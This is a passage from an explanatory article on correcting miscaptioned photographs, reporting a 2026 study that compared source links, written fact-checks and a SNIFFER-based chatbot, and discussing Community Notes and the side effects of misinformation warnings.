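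This helps explain why a forger might add even a decorative photograph, such as the politician's portrait beside a false report of an arrest. An origin label doesn't help here, because the portrait is genuine.

### Notes that address the claim

The same 2026 study tested explanations of what was wrong with a caption. Its main analysis included about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, who judged authentic photographs with false captions. For example, a picture of Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky was captioned as a meeting with New Zealand's prime minister.

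One group received no correction. The other three received the photograph's original caption and a link to its source. Two of those three also received an explanation, one as a written fact-check and the other through a chatbot based on SNIFFER, the program that compares a picture with its caption and with text from the web. The chatbot asked questions about the picture, the evidence and the source before it gave a verdict.

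| Correction | Judging claims correctly | Willingness to share false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | +0.019 (not significant) | −0.120 |
| Written explanation | +0.042 (not significant) | −0.109 |
| Chatbot | +0.097 | −0.122 |

The figures are differences from the uncorrected group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. The chatbot's effect on judgement was very small. A randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would score better than one from the uncorrected group only about 53% of the time. All three corrections reduced people's stated willingness to share false claims by about the same amount, so the conversation added little on that measure. The study didn't measure what people actually shared.

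An earlier evaluation of SNIFFER looked more promising. When people initially thought a miscaptioned picture was genuine, they changed their minds in 87% of cases after reading SNIFFER's explanation. But they were judging the same item SNIFFER had just explained, so the result doesn't show that they could check another item without its help.

The researchers tested that a week later, without giving participants any help, and found no lasting advantage from any correction. The chatbot group had declined by 0.1 points on a five-point scale relative to the uncorrected group. This could be due to chance (p = 0.09), although some separate tests in India and Singapore found clearer declines. One conversation doesn't seem to teach people to check captions themselves, so explanations have to appear with each false claim.

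A useful note on a miscaptioned photograph gives the original context and a source. A note on the flood photograph could say, "This picture shows the river flood of 2019. It was not taken on Tuesday," and link to the news agency's original page. X's Community Notes can provide such corrections, but raters reached agreement on fewer than a third of the posts with miscaptioned pictures.

Notes about claims can also have side effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false stories made people more likely to believe stories without a warning. They also cite a study that found measures against misinformation made people more suspicious of accurate information too.

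Readers may also keep believing the main claim even after a correction about the picture. One participant in India accepted that a photograph had been misused but said the claim about poor workers was still true. If the dam story gives the correct date for its photograph, a note would have to explain that no dam failed and link to evidence, such as a statement from the dam's operator.
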